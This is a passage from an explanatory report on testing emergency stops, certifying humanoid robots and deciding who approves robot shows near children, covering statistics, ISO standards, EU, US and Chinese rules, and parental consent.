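For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a run of operations without complications.

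| Clean presses in a row | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The documentation of reliability, a software library, gives the last figure for an item that has to work 99.9% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the slowest stop. If the slowest of 299 stops took 0.9 seconds, testers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops under the same conditions will take no longer.

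All these figures have the same weak point, which is that they apply only "under the same conditions". The 300 presses in the stop test include only five for each combination, and five presses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. If the robot always falls when somebody presses the wall button in mid-turn, the team will see it in five presses. If it falls one time in five, the team has about a one in three chance of missing it. The team should therefore add presses for the postures that look worst. It should also spread them over several days, people and robots, since 299 presses of one new button on a warm afternoon are weak evidence of how a worn button will work in January.

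If a press fails to stop the robot, the team finds and repairs the cause, then restarts the count of test presses from zero. The final figure won't show how reliable the stop is if the team dismisses the failed press as a fluke and carries on.

Even with a failure rate below 1%, the stop might do nothing up to 12 times in 1,000 hours of use. This assumes a press every 50 minutes, as in the earlier classroom example, for a total of 1,200 presses.

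### Performance levels and the million-hour problem

Engineers want much lower rates than that. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety-related control circuits by how often they fail dangerously per hour. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, gives the range of failure rates for each performance level, from a to e.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If a circuit fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so after T hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that λ is below 3/T.

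| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed to show it | In years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3,000,000 | 342 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30,000,000 | 3,400 |

The ISO clause that IDEC quotes requires an emergency stop to meet at least level c. Showing by testing that the stop fails less than three times in a million hours would take one robot 114 years. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost 14 months, and a single failure would spoil the result. Each hour counts only if someone checks afterwards that the stop still works, because a broken stop looks like a working one until someone presses it.

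Suppliers can make such a record look better by choosing a lower confidence level. A million clean hours support a failure rate below 3 per million hours at 95% confidence, but below 0.7 at 50%. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* notes that engineers often use the 50% figure as their estimate, and urges great care because equipment with that failure rate would have only a 50% chance of a clean record. A buyer should ask which confidence level the supplier used.

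Certification is based instead on an analysis of the circuit. Lundteigen explains that the level depends on whether the circuit has one channel or two, how long its parts last, how many of their dangerous faults it detects by itself, and whether one cause could disable both channels.

Part of that is still testing, but of components. A machine can press a button 100,000 times in a few days. Suppose 10% of the buttons have failed dangerously by then. The standard's formula for the average time to a dangerous failure is:

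MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n)

B10D is the number of presses by which 10% of buttons have failed dangerously, and n is the number of presses a year. If 20 children each press the button once a day on 200 school days a year, n is 4,000 and the average time to a dangerous failure is 250 years. That is about 0.46 dangerous failures per million hours, or 15% of the maximum for level c.

The rest of the allowance has to cover everything else between the button and the motors. Baudoin and Bello (2014) show in *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function* that the whole function can't be better than its weakest part and can be worse. Under the edition of the standard they used, four parts in a row that each reach level e together reach only level d. A certificate for the red button alone is therefore little evidence of how reliably the robot will stop. If the signal passes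 through a computer whose failure rate is unknown, as on the Siemens engineers' humanoid, the complete stop has no level.

The analysis also leaves out some faults, which designers may exclude under conditions set out in a draft standard, ISO (2026). A designer can justify excluding damage to a cable if it runs through a steel duct, but not if it hangs where a toddler can pull it. The calculation doesn't cover design mistakes either. In *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) question the value of even the best failure rates if the designer has overlooked something basic, such as the setting in which people will use the product. They require a test of the complete safety function even when every part has a certificate.

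Both kinds of evidence are necessary because the analysis covers random failures too rare to see in a test, and 300 presses can reveal that the button is wired to the wrong robot.

### What to test again after an update or a new prompt

Unlike a conventional machine, an AI robot may behave quite differently a few months after passing its tests. Its maker can replace the model overnight, and a new prompt can change what the robot does without any change to its code. If the model runs on the maker's servers, the school may not know that anything has changed.

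Hauke and colleagues warn that changes to a control system are especially prone to error, and they use an impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. For a robot near children, the analysis could start from this table.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Stop device, its wiring or radio link, or the safety controller | Everything, from the bench |
| Motors, brakes, gripper, battery, shell or costume | Everything, from the bench |
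| Balancing software, or the AI model that chooses movements | Everything, from the empty room |
| The prompt of a model that chooses movements | Everything, from the empty room |
| A new dance, game or task | The stop test in the new postures and speeds, then dummies and adults |
| The speech model or its prompt, if it can't affect movement | Adults acting as children |
| The room, floor or furniture | The stop test for distance, falls and radio reception, then adults |
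| An update whose contents the maker won't explain | Everything, from the bench |

Even a software change that looks like minor tuning can affect how dangerous a robot's impact is. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* cites a British safety report that lists a robot's software, along with its speed, mass, shape and braking, among the things that determine how hard it hits somebody.

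Adults testing a new speech prompt should try what children will try, such as asking the robot to do a karate kick, keep a secret or chase them, and telling it that they are about to switch it off. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves very little. Even 299 good answers are evidence only about the model, prompt and mix of questions tested.

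Repeating so much testing after every update is expensive, but designers can avoid most of it. If the safety controller caps the robot's speed, force and reach whatever the AI commands, testers can measure the stop at those caps, and much of the result stays valid when the model changes. Without caps, any new model could move the arm faster than anyone has tested.

A venue should also turn off automatic updates and set the robot not to start on any software version that isn't in the test record. This can delay security fixes, so when one is released, the robot should stay off until the team has installed and tested it. Agility Robotics also wants makers to monitor AI models after deployment, because the models' performance can drift as conditions change.

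### A robot in two emergency departments

*Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* (Foster, Stinson and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest published accounts of testing a robot with children in stages. The robot, a small Nao humanoid, danced, talked and led breathing exercises while nurses at two Canadian hospitals put in intravenous lines. AI planning software chose its behaviour, and a research assistant supervised it from a tablet.

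The robot reached the clinical teams in January 2023. They checked that it fitted into a treatment room, tested its movements and speech, and had the serious faults repaired before testing again. Each hospital wrote step-by-step instructions with photographs, and research assistants had a practical session of up to two hours. From October 2023 to July 2024, 25 children used the robot in two rounds, with larger technical changes between the rounds. The developers tested each fix on their own premises before sending it to the hospitals, where a coordinator decided whether the assistants needed retraining.

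In the first round, with 13 children, the robot occasionally didn't stop when asked. Foster and colleagues count this among the minor issues, and it probably was minor for a small robot that mostly talks and dances. But during the design phase, nurses and doctors had insisted on being able to pause the robot or turn it off at once, for example if a child had a seizure. Pressing stop a few hundred times in an empty room would probably have revealed the fault before any child met the robot.

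Developers learned more from the logs than from the complaints. They noticed that sessions never followed certain paths through the program. The robot was designed to end an interaction in some situations, but this had surprised the assistants, who started avoiding the answers that led to it. A robot can therefore go through months of trials with part of its behaviour untested. Every team should compare its logs with a list of everything the robot can do.

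In the second round, with 12 children, the assistants saw fewer glitches, and the sessions continued until they brought no new information. That is a reasonable point to stop looking for usability problems, but rare failures are unlikely to show up in 12 sessions. Even if the stop worked in all of them, its true failure rate could still be about one in five. Foster and colleagues report no stopping times or distances, no count of stop presses and no contact tests with dummies. Their approach of testing in stages is worth copying, but a stronger robot would also need the physical tests.

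### Checklist for a school or museum that did not build the robot

Ask the supplier for:

- [ ] the performance level of the emergency stop, at least c, for the whole path from the button to the motors
- [ ] the stop test record, with the slowest time, the longest distance and every missed stop
- [ ] the results with child-sized dummies, including falls
- [ ] the software version and prompts that the supplier tested, and a promise not to change them without notice
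- [ ] a demonstration of how to free a trapped hand after a stop.

Check in your own room, with no children there:

- [ ] Press the stop devices 60 times in all, during the robot's fastest and most awkward movements. Send the robot back if it misses one.
- [ ] Measure the longest stopping distance and mark it on the floor, beyond the robot's furthest reach.
- [ ] Switch off the Wi-Fi and any radio link while the robot is moving. It should stop safely.
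- [ ] Press two devices and reset one. The robot should stay stopped.
- [ ] Reset both. It should stay still until you start it.
- [ ] Ask two colleagues to behave like your most difficult pupils for half an hour.

Every day, before the children come in:

- [ ] Compare the software version with the test record.
- [ ] Press every stop device once while the robot moves, and write down the result.
- [ ] Keep the robot switched off if anything has changed and nobody can say what.

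## Who should decide that a robot is ready

After a robot has been tested, someone still has to read the results and decide whether it may perform a particular dance in a particular room for a particular group of five-year-olds. Eight parties have some claim to that decision, and those who know the most about the robot usually earn money when it performs.

| Party | What they know | What they could gain or lose | What they can do today |
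|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The design, the software and past failures | Sales and investment; recalls and lawsuits | Put the robot on sale, usually after declaring it safe themselves |
| Independent certifier | How the robot compares with a standard | Fees and reputation | Refuse a certificate, where the law or a buyer requires one |
| Regulator | Accidents across many makers and venues | Blame for an injury, little credit for a good show | Set rules, order recalls and fine companies |
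| Research ethics board | The plan for a study and its risks | The institution's reputation | Reject, change or end a study |
| School or venue | The room, the children and the timetable | Ticket sales or a memorable lesson; legal claims | Refuse to let the robot in |
| Operator | How this robot behaved this morning | Wages and the next booking | Leave it switched off, or stop it |
| Parent | Their own child | The child's safety and enjoyment | Keep the child away |
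| Child | Whether she is frightened or bored | Her own body | Walk away, if the adults let her |

### Makers and their safety staff

The maker has the best information. It has the source code, the results of failed tests and often the logs of every robot it has sold, so it can learn from a fall in Osaka before a school in Leeds has the same fault. It is also the only party in the table that can correct the design.

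The company also gains the most from declaring the robot ready early. If it needs to impress investors in March, it can't easily listen to an engineer who wants to wait until June.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, alleged such a conflict when he sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that executives weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most direct written complaints. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

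A safety head who reports to the person responsible for the launch date is in a weak position to delay it. A company can strengthen that position by letting the safety head block a release and speak directly to the board, and by requiring anyone who overrules a block to do so in writing. A school can ask who at the supplier can block a release and when they last did. If the supplier can't name anyone, it is probably basing its release decisions on the sales schedule.

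### Outside assessors and regulators

An independent certifier sees robots from many makers and gains nothing from the success of any particular model. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, governments authorise outside assessors called notified bodies. Their staff may not design, sell, own or use the machines they assess, or offer consultancy on them. The pay of their managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments.

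These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the maker normally chooses and pays the assessor. A stronger objection is that the certifier judges the product, usually in a laboratory, so it doesn't test the robot on the kindergarten's rubber mat or assess a kick that somebody later adds to the routine.

Only a regulator can bind every maker and venue, and it can spot a pattern in accidents that look like bad luck to each venue. But a regulator gets the blame if a child is hurt, while few people notice the shows and therapy sessions that its refusals prevented, so an official has reasons to refuse too often. A regulator can also lose its capacity quickly, as when President Trump removed three of the five members of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025.

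### Ethics boards see only research

A research ethics board is the only party whose normal job is to examine a study's plan before the first child takes part. Its members consider distress and privacy as well as injuries, and they can demand changes or end the study.

Few review boards can judge the software that keeps a humanoid upright. They can also review only what somebody calls research, so a company can avoid review by calling its trial a "demonstration". The same robot may need a long application before it meets 12 children at a university, but no application before it dances for 200 at a shopping centre.

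Lemaignan and colleagues argue that ethical work with autistic people should go beyond formal approval and include them in the design. Before the robot arrived in the school corridor, pupils discussed in focus groups what it should do. Their teachers and an autistic academic then added to those ideas. The team also kept the robot off the internet and stored no video or sound. A museum without an ethics board could do most of this too.

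### Schools, venues and operators

The best argument for deciding locally is that people on site know things no certifier does. A teacher knows that one boy runs when he is excited and that another panics at loud noises. The venue's staff know that its fire door opens into the space behind the stage.

Few schools can check whether a stop circuit is sound, though, so a head teacher who approves a robot may only be repeating what the supplier told her. Schools and museums also have their own reasons to keep using a robot, such as a museum's ticket sales. The English school may have been right to keep Pepper even though two pupils disliked it, but the pupils didn't make that decision.

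The operator is closest to the robot and may be the first to notice a problem, such as a knee that sounds different. He can keep the robot off the stage, and only the show is lost. But he usually earns his money by starting it, and he may have little training. He should therefore always have the power to keep the robot from performing, but never to approve it on his own.

### Parents and children

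A parent cares more about the child than anyone else in the table, and usually has no financial interest in the show. But she can't inspect the robot. She has to rely on a letter from the school, which relies on a brochure from the supplier, and if all the other families have signed, she may not want her son to be the only one left behind.

The child has the strongest personal claim to decide, because the robot might hit her in the face. Only she knows how the robot makes her feel. But a five-year-old can't foresee a kick, and she may beg to hug a machine that could break her arm. Adults should always let her refuse to take part, but they shouldn't treat her enthusiasm as evidence that the robot is safe.

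### Self-declaration in the European Union

EU law mostly governs whether a company may sell a robot, and does not settle whether that robot may perform in front of a particular class.

The older machinery directive applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it in January 2027, and robots lawfully placed on the market under the directive before then can stay on the market. Under both laws, the maker of an ordinary machine assesses it, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark without any outside check.

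Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A, such as vehicle lifts, must be assessed by an outside assessor called a notified body. Part A also has two entries on AI, which cover safety components and built-in safety systems whose behaviour evolves, wholly or partly, through machine learning. For a complete machine, the notified body has to examine only those systems.

Suppose an AI model chooses a humanoid robot's every step and kick, while a conventional circuit stops it. Keeping the AI out of the stop is the better design, but it also probably keeps the robot off the Part A list, because the model performs no safety function. The maker can then declare the whole robot safe on its own authority. Lawyers can also dispute whether a model that stopped learning before the sale counts as "self-evolving".

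Part B includes logic units that perform safety functions and devices that detect people. Makers can assess these themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

The Commission can change both lists. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards covering the relevant requirements or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Humanoids that perform near the public seem to meet both of these further conditions. The Commission would still have to show that the risk is serious, based on the likelihood and severity of injuries and any available accident data. Any member state can ask the Commission to examine a category.

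A member state can also act without waiting for the Commission. Article 5 allows national rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as the rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. A country could therefore require a rigid barrier and a trained watcher at every robot show.

The regulation excludes "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks", which presumably means rides, though a park might claim that the exclusion also covers its custom-built show robot. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties for the change. A modification is substantial if it is a physical or digital change that the maker didn't plan for, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for certain new protective measures. A museum that programs its robot to do a spinning kick could therefore count as a manufacturer for that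 change.

### The delayed AI rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules and left a gap that may last until August 2028.

Until then, makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI is safe. However, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). That standard covers how an organisation manages quality, so makers can't use it to find out how reliably a robot must recognise a toddler.

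The gap is narrower than it may sound. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, points out that the essential health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full. A robot that kicks children violates those requirements whether or not AI controls its movements.

Families mainly lack evidence. Ståhl and Romani, who write for Europe's trade unions, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The girl's family in Xiangyang had a similar problem when they asked for the robot's logs and got nothing. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to publish a timetable and finish well before 2028.

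The 2026 regulation also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The preamble leaves out AI that serves only convenience or performance, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A model that chooses a humanoid's kicks should count under the definition, though makers will probably prefer to rely on the preamble.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI in schools that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception might cover a robot that detects fear so that it can stop, but it would not cover one that scores how bored the class looks.

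### When a robot is a toy

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if they also have other uses. Whether a product has play value depends on the use its maker intends or a parent could reasonably foresee. A small robot that tells stories and dances is probably a toy even if it isn't labelled as one, while a humanoid sold to do laundry probably isn't, even if children dress it up.

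The toy rules are better here than the machinery rules in one respect, because they require makers to consider how children behave. According to the preamble, children are generally less careful than the average adult. Makers of digitally connected toys must also consider risks to mental health. If a toy uses AI as a safety component and toys of its type require an outside assessment, the AI counts as high-risk, even if the maker is allowed to skip that assessment by following standards.

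Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it won't apply until 1 August 2030. The regulation also excludes automatic machines intended for public use, so it won't help much with a robot built for museum shows.

### ISO 13482 and whose behaviour counts as normal

ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely applies to a robot in a home or classroom. The 2014 edition excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. The new edition widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and commercial use.

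The 2024 draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has separate parts on mental stress, contact between people and robots, autonomous decisions, and moving a robot in an emergency. For most hazards, it also covers how to verify that the protection works. ISO was still waiting for approval of the final draft in June 2026, so a buyer should ask which edition or draft a supplier's certificate refers to.

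Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on how people and robots change each other's behaviour, so nobody can establish it by examining the robot alone. For example, a robot might slow down because a girl is near, and she might take the slow movement as an invitation to climb onto its foot. Each reaction is reasonable by itself, but together they put her in danger.

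Lee says the standard acknowledges hazards of this kind but sets no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement. The first two complaints are serious, but the complaint about enforcement should be directed at lawmakers, who have to set the penalties because a standards body can't fine anyone.

Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal behaviour. If engineers tune a robot to the way healthy adults walk, a toddler's sudden sideways wobble becomes an exception. He notes that the working groups don't systematically include older people, who are the main intended users of many care robots. The groups probably don't systematically include children either. Since young children can't serve on them, teachers, paediatricians and parents of disabled children should.

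The draft has an annex that links its clauses to the Machinery Regulation. If the Commission recognises the finished standard, authorities will presume that a robot that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which would give the committee's view of normal behaviour nearly the force of law.

### Recalls and lawsuits in the United States

The United States doesn't require approval before a company sells an ordinary consumer robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards and order recalls, but it must rely on voluntary industry standards when they adequately reduce the risk and companies largely follow them. A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

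Products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under face stricter rules. A laboratory that the commission accepts must test them against the safety rules that apply, and the maker or importer must issue a certificate based on the results. A toy robot dog for six-year-olds therefore needs an outside test, while a 30-kilogram humanoid for the whole family can go on sale without one, even though it may do housework beside a child of the same age.

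A robot that a museum buys for its shows is harder to assign to a regulator, because the commission's powers cover products that consumers buy or use. Workplace safety law protects the museum's staff but generally not the children who visit.

After an injury, the family can sue the maker over a defective product and the venue over carelessness. This gives both a reason to take care beforehand. A court can also order a company to hand over logs it doesn't want to share. But compensation comes only after a child has been hurt, and only if the company has the money to pay it.

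### Few rules for robot shows in China

In late August 2026, the magazine 中国新闻周刊 found no common standard for robot shows in China and no clear answer to whether operators need a licence. The park manager the magazine calls Huang Nan, who bans large movements near children, said that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it. One leading maker's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer robots cost less than 10,000. A beginner can quickly learn to use the remote control.

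Huang's park trains all its staff, uses four regular operators and assigns both an operator and a safety officer to every performance. Other venues keep the robot on a stage or behind a cordon, or set age and height limits for anyone who interacts with it. These measures are all voluntary, and Huang said operators don't know how much they would have to do to comply.

Good operators can't prevent every accident either. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu, which had no physical barrier, and knocked over an elderly spectator in the front row. One research firm expects the Chinese robot rental market to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. At that rate, many operators must be new to the work.

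Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want robots to be assessed for safety and approved before they are used in public places such as malls and schools. They also want mandatory accident reporting, standard rental contracts, rules on who is liable, and common standards for operator training. Beijing's trial of electronic fences and safety officers is a step in this direction, but it covers only commercial shows in that city.

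China relies heavily on liability in the meantime. Its Civil Code makes those who run public venues liable if they fail to protect visitors, and a kindergarten generally has to prove that it did its duty when a young child is hurt in its care. But small operators may be unable to pay. The family in Xiangyang at one point asked for 150,000 yuan, about one and a half times the price of that 99,000-yuan humanoid. A rental firm with one robot and no insurance could owe more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help, partly because an insurer would ask about barriers before the show.

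### Parental permission and the child's agreement

Researchers usually need a parent's permission before a child takes part in a study. The child's own agreement, called assent, is separate. US federal rules on research with children define assent as active agreement, so failing to object is not enough. By that standard, a girl who merely stands still as a robot approaches has not assented.

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them, but not the right to decide. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. A three-year-old can show that she wants to leave, and a ten-year-old can also say which of the robot's activities seem stupid or frightening.

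A child's right to withdraw means little if she has nowhere else to go. Lemaignan and colleagues obtained agreement from parents and children, and any pupil was free to ignore the robot, but one pupil had to use a different door to avoid it. A child who refuses should have an ordinary route that avoids the robot and an equally pleasant activity elsewhere, and she shouldn't have to explain herself in front of the class.

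UNICEF updated its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. Its ten requirements for governments and companies include regulation and oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, and the inclusion of children in decisions about AI. The English study used an earlier version with nine principles, and Lemaignan and colleagues found that these only partly dealt with the problems of physical robots. UNICEF's guidance is useful as a list of duties, but it isn't law, and it doesn't specify the speed or force at which a robot becomes unsafe.

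Both versions address governments and companies, which should be responsible for safety. A robot's foot moving at three metres per second hits a child just as hard if a parent has signed a waiver. The parent probably can't judge the risk when signing, and can't consent for another family's child who wanders in from the next gallery. Courts in several US states won't enforce a waiver that a parent signs on a child's behalf.

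Parents let their children ski, climb trees and ride bicycles, which can cause injuries worse than a few lost teeth. But parents understand roughly what happens when a child falls off a bicycle, and a child can't learn to ride without some risk. Humanoid shows are different because nobody can yet give parents a reliable injury rate, and because a barrier removes most of the risk while leaving the show almost unchanged.

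Parental permission is suitable for choices that remain once the robot is safe enough, such as whether a shy child should meet it or whether the school may film the session. The school should therefore decide whether the robot is safe enough before it sends out the permission form. The form should name the robot and the person who will hold the emergency stop, describe how the robot moves and how far it will be from the children, and mention any recording.

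### Three ways to share the decision

Suppose a kindergarten wants to take 20 five-year-olds to a museum where a 35-kilogram humanoid dances. The three arrangements below would treat the visit quite differently.

| Arrangement | Who has to say yes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable official | A city inspector | A day's inspection for each show, and a queue | Somebody changes the routine after the inspector leaves |
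| Certificate plus local approval | An outside assessor for the robot; the museum and kindergarten for the visit | The certificate, then about half a day in the room | Each side assumes that the other has dealt with a danger |
| Veto for each party | Everybody | Many cancelled visits | People refuse safe shows and stay silent about dangerous ones |

If one official is accountable for deciding that a robot is ready, everybody knows whom to ask and who must answer afterwards. For a dancing robot, that official would watch the dance, measure the distance to the front row and sign the approval. This would have been an improvement on Xiangyang, where the museum, the company running it and its operator shared responsibility.

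If a city has 200 shows a month and each inspection takes a day, it needs ten inspectors working 20 days each. With only five, the queue grows by 100 shows every month. An inspector also sees only one performance. If the museum adds a kick to the robot's routine the following week, or lets children in during a rehearsal, the approval may not cover what happens. Since nobody will blame the inspector for a cancelled visit, he may also refuse a harmless tabletop robot that the children would have enjoyed.

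A certificate plus local approval lets each party check what it knows about. An outside assessor checks the robot's stop, its limits on speed and force, and how it falls, and states the distance and movements for which the certificate is valid. The museum and the kindergarten then check the room and the group. Industry is moving in a similar direction. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on a US standard that sets out the duties of companies that use mobile robots.

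The cost per robot depends on how many identical robots share a certificate. If an assessment costs €50,000 (an assumed figure), it adds €100 to the price of each of 500 robots. A small theatre that builds one robot pays the whole amount, and will probably cancel the show or ignore the rule.

The danger is that the venue overlooks the conditions of the assessor's approval. The assessor may permit a kick only if the audience stays three metres away, but museum staff may notice only the word "certified" and put the children at one metre. Local approval is also weak if the venue approves itself. In Xiangyang the same company ran the museum and employed the operator, so the venue's signature would have added little. The kindergarten needs to give its own approval, and a teacher should see the stage before the day of the visit.

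Giving each party a veto protects anyone the others might overrule. But if each of 20 families independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal cancels the trip, about 64% of trips (1 − 0.95^20) would be cancelled, even with a perfectly safe robot. If each family decides only for its own child, an average of one child per trip would miss the show.

Vetoes also give less protection than they appear to. Eight parties with vetoes don't provide eight separate inspections, because the parents rely on the kindergarten, the kindergarten relies on the museum, and the museum relies on the maker. If the maker has missed a fault, everyone may approve the robot. The other 19 families may also pressure the last one to agree, so parents should be able to refuse privately.

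### Many people can refuse and few can approve

The best arrangement is to require both a certificate and local approval, and to give everyone else a limited veto. The stop button follows the same principle, since anyone may press it but only a trained adult may reset it.

| When | Who | What they confirm | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the museum buys or hires the robot | Outside assessor | The stop, the speed and force limits, and the conditions of use | Keeps the robot away from children |
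| The day before | The museum's safety officer | The room, the barrier, the routine and the software version | Cancels the visit until somebody corrects the fault |
| The day before | A kindergarten teacher | The distance, the exits and enough adults for the group | Keeps the whole group at home |
| Before the trip | Each parent | The child may go | Keeps that child out |
| During the show | Watcher, operator or teacher | Nothing has changed | Stops the robot |
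| At any time | Each child | She still wants to be there | Pauses the robot if she is near it, and lets her leave |

The safety officer shouldn't sell tickets or operate the robot. The museum's director should be named as the person responsible for the decision, which keeps the main advantage of the single official. If a parent or staff member gives a safety reason for refusing, such as a gap in the barrier, the show waits until the safety officer has checked it and replied in writing. A parent who dislikes robots can keep their own child away, but that isn't a good enough reason to cancel the trip for the other 19 children.

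A city can add its own inspector for the most dangerous shows, such as ones where a heavy humanoid kicks or jumps. A teacher alone can approve a light tabletop robot whose motors are too weak to hurt a finger.

Some children will still miss out under this arrangement. A rural kindergarten may never find a certified show it can afford. If the show is a dance performance, the children miss an enjoyable afternoon, and a video or a smaller robot can make up for some of that. The loss is greater if the robot helps a child through a painful procedure or lets a boy who can't speak play with his friends. An assessor with a waiting list should assess those robots first. Until then, a clinic can often use a gentler version, with the robot seated, its arms slowed or an adult approving each movement.

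An approval should end when a change requires new tests, when the age group changes, or after any injury or near miss. The person who signed it shouldn't decide alone whether the robot can return, because concluding that it wasn't ready would mean admitting their own mistake. After an injury, the museum should give copies of the logs and camera footage to the family and an outside investigator before anyone restarts the robot.
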